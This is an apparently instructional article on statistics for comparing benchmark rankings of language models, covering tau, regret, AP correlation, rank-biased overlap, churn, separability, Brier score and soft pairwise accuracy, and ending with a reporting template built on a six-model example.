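Regret should be reported alongside tau. It is the difference in reference score between the best model and the model a suite ranks first. In the first section, suites P, R and S ranked four models with reference scores of 80, 74, 73 and 60. P and R both have a tau of 0.67, but P ranks A first, for a regret of 0, while R ranks B first, for a regret of 6 points. S also has a regret of 0, although its tau is 0.

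Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, also found that similar tau values can hide a difference in how often the top choice matches. They ranked eight answers to each of 700 queries, using marking criteria written by models and by experts. Rankings based on criteria from GPT-5.2 and from a small specialized model agreed with the expert rankings about equally well, with an average tau-b of 0.35 and 0.36. But the small model's criteria picked one of the experts' top answers for 38% of queries, compared with 22% for GPT-5.2's.

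A loss of zero can be due to luck, so the builder should also compute the loss in each bootstrap replicate. In the six-model example, A comes first on both suites, so the loss is zero. If the models' scores have equal and independent errors, A stays first in about 77% of replicates of the synthetic suite. C comes first in about 17%, with a loss of 5 points, and B in about 6%, with a loss of 4 points. The average loss is about 1.1 points.

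Noise in the reference inflates the loss. If two models are equally good and the standard error of their gap on the reference is 2 points, picking one at random appears to lose 0.8 points on average. A fair baseline is the loss from picking the winner on a second sample of reference items, which would also appear to be 0.8 points on average in this example.

### Drawing up a shortlist

Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, adapted tau to give errors near the top more weight. Their *AP correlation* compares each model only with the models above it in the ranking under test:

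AP correlation = 2/(k − 1) × (sum of C(i)/(i − 1) for places i = 2 to k) − 1.

In AP correlation, C(i) is the number of models ranked above place i that the reference also ranks above the model in that place. Second place depends on a single comparison, so an error there lowers the coefficient as much as getting every comparison wrong for the model in last place. If errors are equally likely throughout the ranking, AP correlation equals tau on average. It is lower than tau when errors concentrate near the top.

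In their example, one ranking of eight systems is 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 and another is 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 5, 6. Each has five discordant pairs and a tau of 0.64, but AP correlation is 0.24 for the first ranking and 0.77 for the second.

Tau can be high even when the top of the ranking is wrong. Yilmaz and colleagues re-ranked the systems in a TREC evaluation using only the relevant documents that one participant had found. Tau with the official ranking was 0.95, above the usual 0.9 threshold, but the new top system was 11th in the official ranking. AP correlation was lower, at 0.86.

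*A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) describes rank-biased overlap (RBO), which compares two rankings at every depth. At depth d, it takes the number of models that appear in the top d of both rankings and divides it by d. RBO is the weighted average of these fractions, with weight (1 − p) × p^(d − 1) at depth d, where p is between 0 and 1. A smaller p puts more weight on the first few places. The table uses p = 0.5 and the four-model suites.

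| Suite | Order | Tau | AP correlation | RBO | Loss at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | A, C, B, D | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0 |
| R | B, A, C, D | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 6 |
| S | A, D, C, B | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0 |

RBO runs from 0 to 1, and a random order of these four models would average 0.47, so R's 0.50 is poor. With p = 0.9, the three values would be 0.96, 0.90 and 0.93, which hardly distinguish the suites, so a reader needs to know p. RBO's main advantage is that it can compare lists that share only some of their models, such as a builder's panel and a public leaderboard. For incomplete lists, it gives a lower and an upper bound.

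*Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) applied both measures to SynDL, a search test with relevance judgments made by language models. Both were clearly lower than tau, and the paper concludes that such judgments fail to identify the best systems. The lower AP correlation supports this conclusion. The lower RBO is harder to interpret because RBO is on a different scale from tau. The human and model judgments also covered different queries, which may have contributed to the lower values.

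Top-weighted measures still ignore the size of the gaps between models' scores. If the top two models are nearly tied, swapping them lowers AP correlation a lot, but a buyer who picks the second-best model gives up almost no performance. The score lost by choosing the synthetic benchmark's top-ranked model instead of the best one should therefore also be reported.

A simpler check is to recompute tau without the weakest models. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) reports that tau between rankings based on human and automatic judgments was 0.89 for all 75 systems and 0.84 for the top 60. These values imply about 153 reversed pairs among all 75 systems and 142 among the top 60, so including the 15 weakest systems added 1,005 pairs but only about ten reversals.

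For a shortlist of fixed length k, the simplest measure is *churn*, the share of the top k that changes:

churn = (k − number of models in both top-k lists) / k.

Afolabi and Lee report churn for the 16 document-reading models in *RankShift*. In the most unstable comparison, they scored the same outputs in two ways. One method compared the text with structured annotations and could merge neighbouring segments before matching them. The other used a formatted version of the same annotations and matched segments one to one. Changing the scoring method reversed the order of 36% of the model pairs and replaced three of the top five models, a churn of 0.60. Two random top fives from 16 models would have an average churn of 0.69, so the top five was only slightly more stable than chance. GLM-OCR fell from second to 13th.

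Even when tau is fairly high, two rankings can differ in ways that matter for a shortlist. Tau between digital and scanned pages was 0.80, and only one model dropped out of the top five, but that model fell from first on digital pages to sixth on scanned pages.

### Tracking progress

A developer who tests successive versions of a model wants to know whether each is better than the last, and often by how much. Suppose F, D and B in the six-model example are three versions of one model. Their reference scores are 50, 70 and 78, and their synthetic scores are 72, 84 and 88. Both suites put the versions in the same order, but the gains are 20 and 8 points on the reference suite and only 12 and 4 on the synthetic one. The 4-point gain is less than twice its standard error of 2.2 points, so the synthetic suite leaves some doubt about whether the newest version is better than the one before it.

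Bowyer and colleagues say short tests can be used to track a model during training, and they report the typical error in predicted benchmark scores alongside tau. The builder of a synthetic suite can report this error too, by fitting a line that predicts reference scores from synthetic scores on some models and measuring its errors on others. For comparing successive versions of a model, the error in the predicted gain is more useful than the error in each score.

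### Counting the pairs that both suites separate

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built bootstrap intervals into their measures of agreement. Their suite, Arena-Hard-Auto, has 500 demanding requests that a language model selected from 200,000 real Chatbot Arena queries. They compute a 95% interval for every model's score and define two measures:

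- **Separability** is the share of model pairs whose intervals do not overlap.
- **Agreement with confidence** gives a pair 1 if both suites separate it and agree on the order, −1 if both separate it and disagree, and 0 if either suite can't separate it. The result is the average over pairs.

The table compares three suites with Chatbot Arena on the same 20 models.

| Measure | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
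|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Tau | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The paper describes agreement as an average over all pairs. Under that definition, agreement could not exceed separability, but Arena-Hard-Auto's does. LMSYS's earlier *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) counts only pairs that the reference separates, which fits the figures.

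MT-Bench's agreement with human voters is only 26.6%, almost entirely because of pairs it can't separate. It separates about 43 of the 190 pairs, while Chatbot Arena separates 163. If MT-Bench ordered all 43 as the voters did, its agreement would be 43/163, or 26%. More items could help it separate more pairs. If the low score came from contradicting the voters, the benchmark would need different items instead.

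A single average hides this distinction, so it is better to report the counts. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) gives percentages consistent with ten models and 45 pairs, all of which Chatbot Arena separated, so we can work out the counts.

| Suite | Agreement with confidence | Same order | Opposite order | Not separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's new suite | 84.4% | 38 | 0 | 7 |
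| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 75.5% | 35 | 1 | 9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 64.4% | 31 | 2 | 12 |

Contradictions are rare in all three suites, which differ mainly in how many pairs they separate.

Two models' intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is clear, as with two generators' taus, so separability understates what a suite can distinguish. Generated answer keys can also reduce separability. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), a paired test distinguished 72% of pairs of search systems using human judgments and 65% using GPT-3.5's.

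### Giving partial credit for near ties

A measure can use the degree of confidence in each pair's order instead of sorting pairs into separated and unseparated. Li and colleagues treat a suite's results as forecasts, each giving the probability that one model in a pair is better than the other. The *Brier score* is the average squared error of these forecasts, so lower is better. If the forecast gives the better model a 90% chance of being ahead, the squared error is 0.01. If it gives a 60% chance, the error is 0.16. When those chances go to the worse model instead, the errors are 0.81 and 0.36, so confident mistakes raise the score most.

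Arena-Hard-Auto scored 0.07, MT-Bench 0.09 and AlpacaEval 0.11, where lower is better. MT-Bench does better than AlpacaEval on this measure, although its agreement with confidence is far lower. The confidence of MT-Bench's rankings was often too low, but AlpacaEval more often gave wrong rankings with high confidence.

The Brier score treats the reference order as certain. *Soft pairwise accuracy*, which Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, allows for uncertainty in both rankings:

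soft pairwise accuracy = average over pairs of 1 − |p₁ − p₂|.

Here p₁ and p₂ are one-sided p-values from the two rankings for the claim that the first model in the pair is better. A value near 0 means it is clearly better, 0.5 means the models are tied, and a value near 1 means it is clearly worse. To compute each value, the researchers repeatedly swap the two models' results on random items and count how often the first model's lead is at least as large as the observed lead.

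The next table shows the two discordant pairs in the six-model example, again with a standard error of 2.9 points for gaps on the reference.

| Pair | p on the reference | p on the synthetic suite | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| D and E | 0.003 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Soft pairwise accuracy penalizes reversing D and E about twice as much as reversing B and C, because the order of D and E was nearly certain in the reference. Over all 15 pairs, soft pairwise accuracy is 0.91, while the plain share of concordant pairs is 0.87.

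Thompson and colleagues developed soft pairwise accuracy to find which automatic translation scores best match human judgments. On one English–German test with 14 translation systems, the share of concordant pairs took only 11 different values for 21 automatic scores, including a five-way tie. Soft pairwise accuracy gave each score a different value. Across six tests, it also yielded 31% more statistically significant differences between the scores on average. WMT, a yearly translation evaluation, adopted it in 2024.

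This measure works best when the suites have similar precision. A synthetic suite with far more items than its reference may separate a pair of models that the reference can't. It then scores lower on this measure, even if its ordering of the pair is correct.

### Does a suite distinguish models at all?

A separate set of scores describes the suite itself. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, published in January 2026, assessed 15 benchmarks with 11 models. Their *ranking consistency* is a benchmark's average tau with the others in its field, and they call values above 0.7 high. Their *discriminability* is

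(standard deviation of scores / mean score) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart).

They consider values above 0.4 good and below 0.2 poor. ARC, a set of school science questions, tied for the highest consistency (0.79) but had the lowest discriminability (0.11). A benchmark can therefore rank models much as other benchmarks do while giving many of them similar scores.

One weakness of the discriminability formula is that dividing by the mean favours hard suites. If the same gaps between models occur around an average of 20% instead of 80%, discriminability is four times as high. IFBench, with scores from 11% to 32%, gets 0.31, while MATH-500 gets only 0.16 although its scores have a wider range, from 49% to 87%.

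The fixed 2-point threshold also ignores the number of items. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and any two different scores count as meaningfully different. AIME 2024 therefore has one of the highest discriminability scores, 0.74, even though chance can easily move a model's score by several points. The share of model pairs that a suite can separate, given its standard errors, is a safer measure.

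Qian and colleagues acknowledge that using benchmarks to judge benchmarks is circular, which is why they don't rely on consistency alone.

### A reporting template

A report should include pair counts and the unit of resampling, as *RankShift* shows. In the comparison where 36% of pairs reversed, or 43 of 120, the paper also gives a tau of 0.23, which would imply 46 reversals if there were no ties. Exact counts would remove the ambiguity. The unit of resampling matters because resampling pages gave an interval equivalent to a tau of about 0.22 to 0.40, while resampling models gave −0.28 to 0.70.

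The report should also include the chance ceiling. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) recommends publishing an upper bound of this kind. A builder who claims that the suite preserves the ranking should state the margin they chose in advance.

The template below uses the six-model example, with 300 items in each suite. A pair of models counts as resolved only if both suites distinguish the two models with 95% confidence, after correcting for the number of pairs.

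| Report | Six-model example |
|---|---|
| Panel, with exact versions and how the builder chose them | Models A to F, scoring 50% to 82% on the reference |
| Reference, with its size and scoring rules | Established suite of 300 items, with the same prompts and scoring as the synthetic suite |
| Pair counts | 13 concordant, 2 discordant, 0 tied |
| Tau, and tau without the weakest models | 0.73 for all six, 0.60 without F |
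| Chance ceiling, and how the builder estimated it | About 0.9, from the reference gaps and both suites' standard errors |
| 95% interval, with the unit of resampling | About 0.47 to 1, drawing items separately from both suites and keeping the models fixed |
| Resolved pairs | 6, all in the same order: A–D and the five pairs with F |
| Unresolved pairs | 9: A–B, A–C, A–E, B–C, B–D, B–E, C–D, C–E and D–E |
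| Loss at the top | 0 points; average of 1.1 when resampling the synthetic items, with A first in 77% of replicates |
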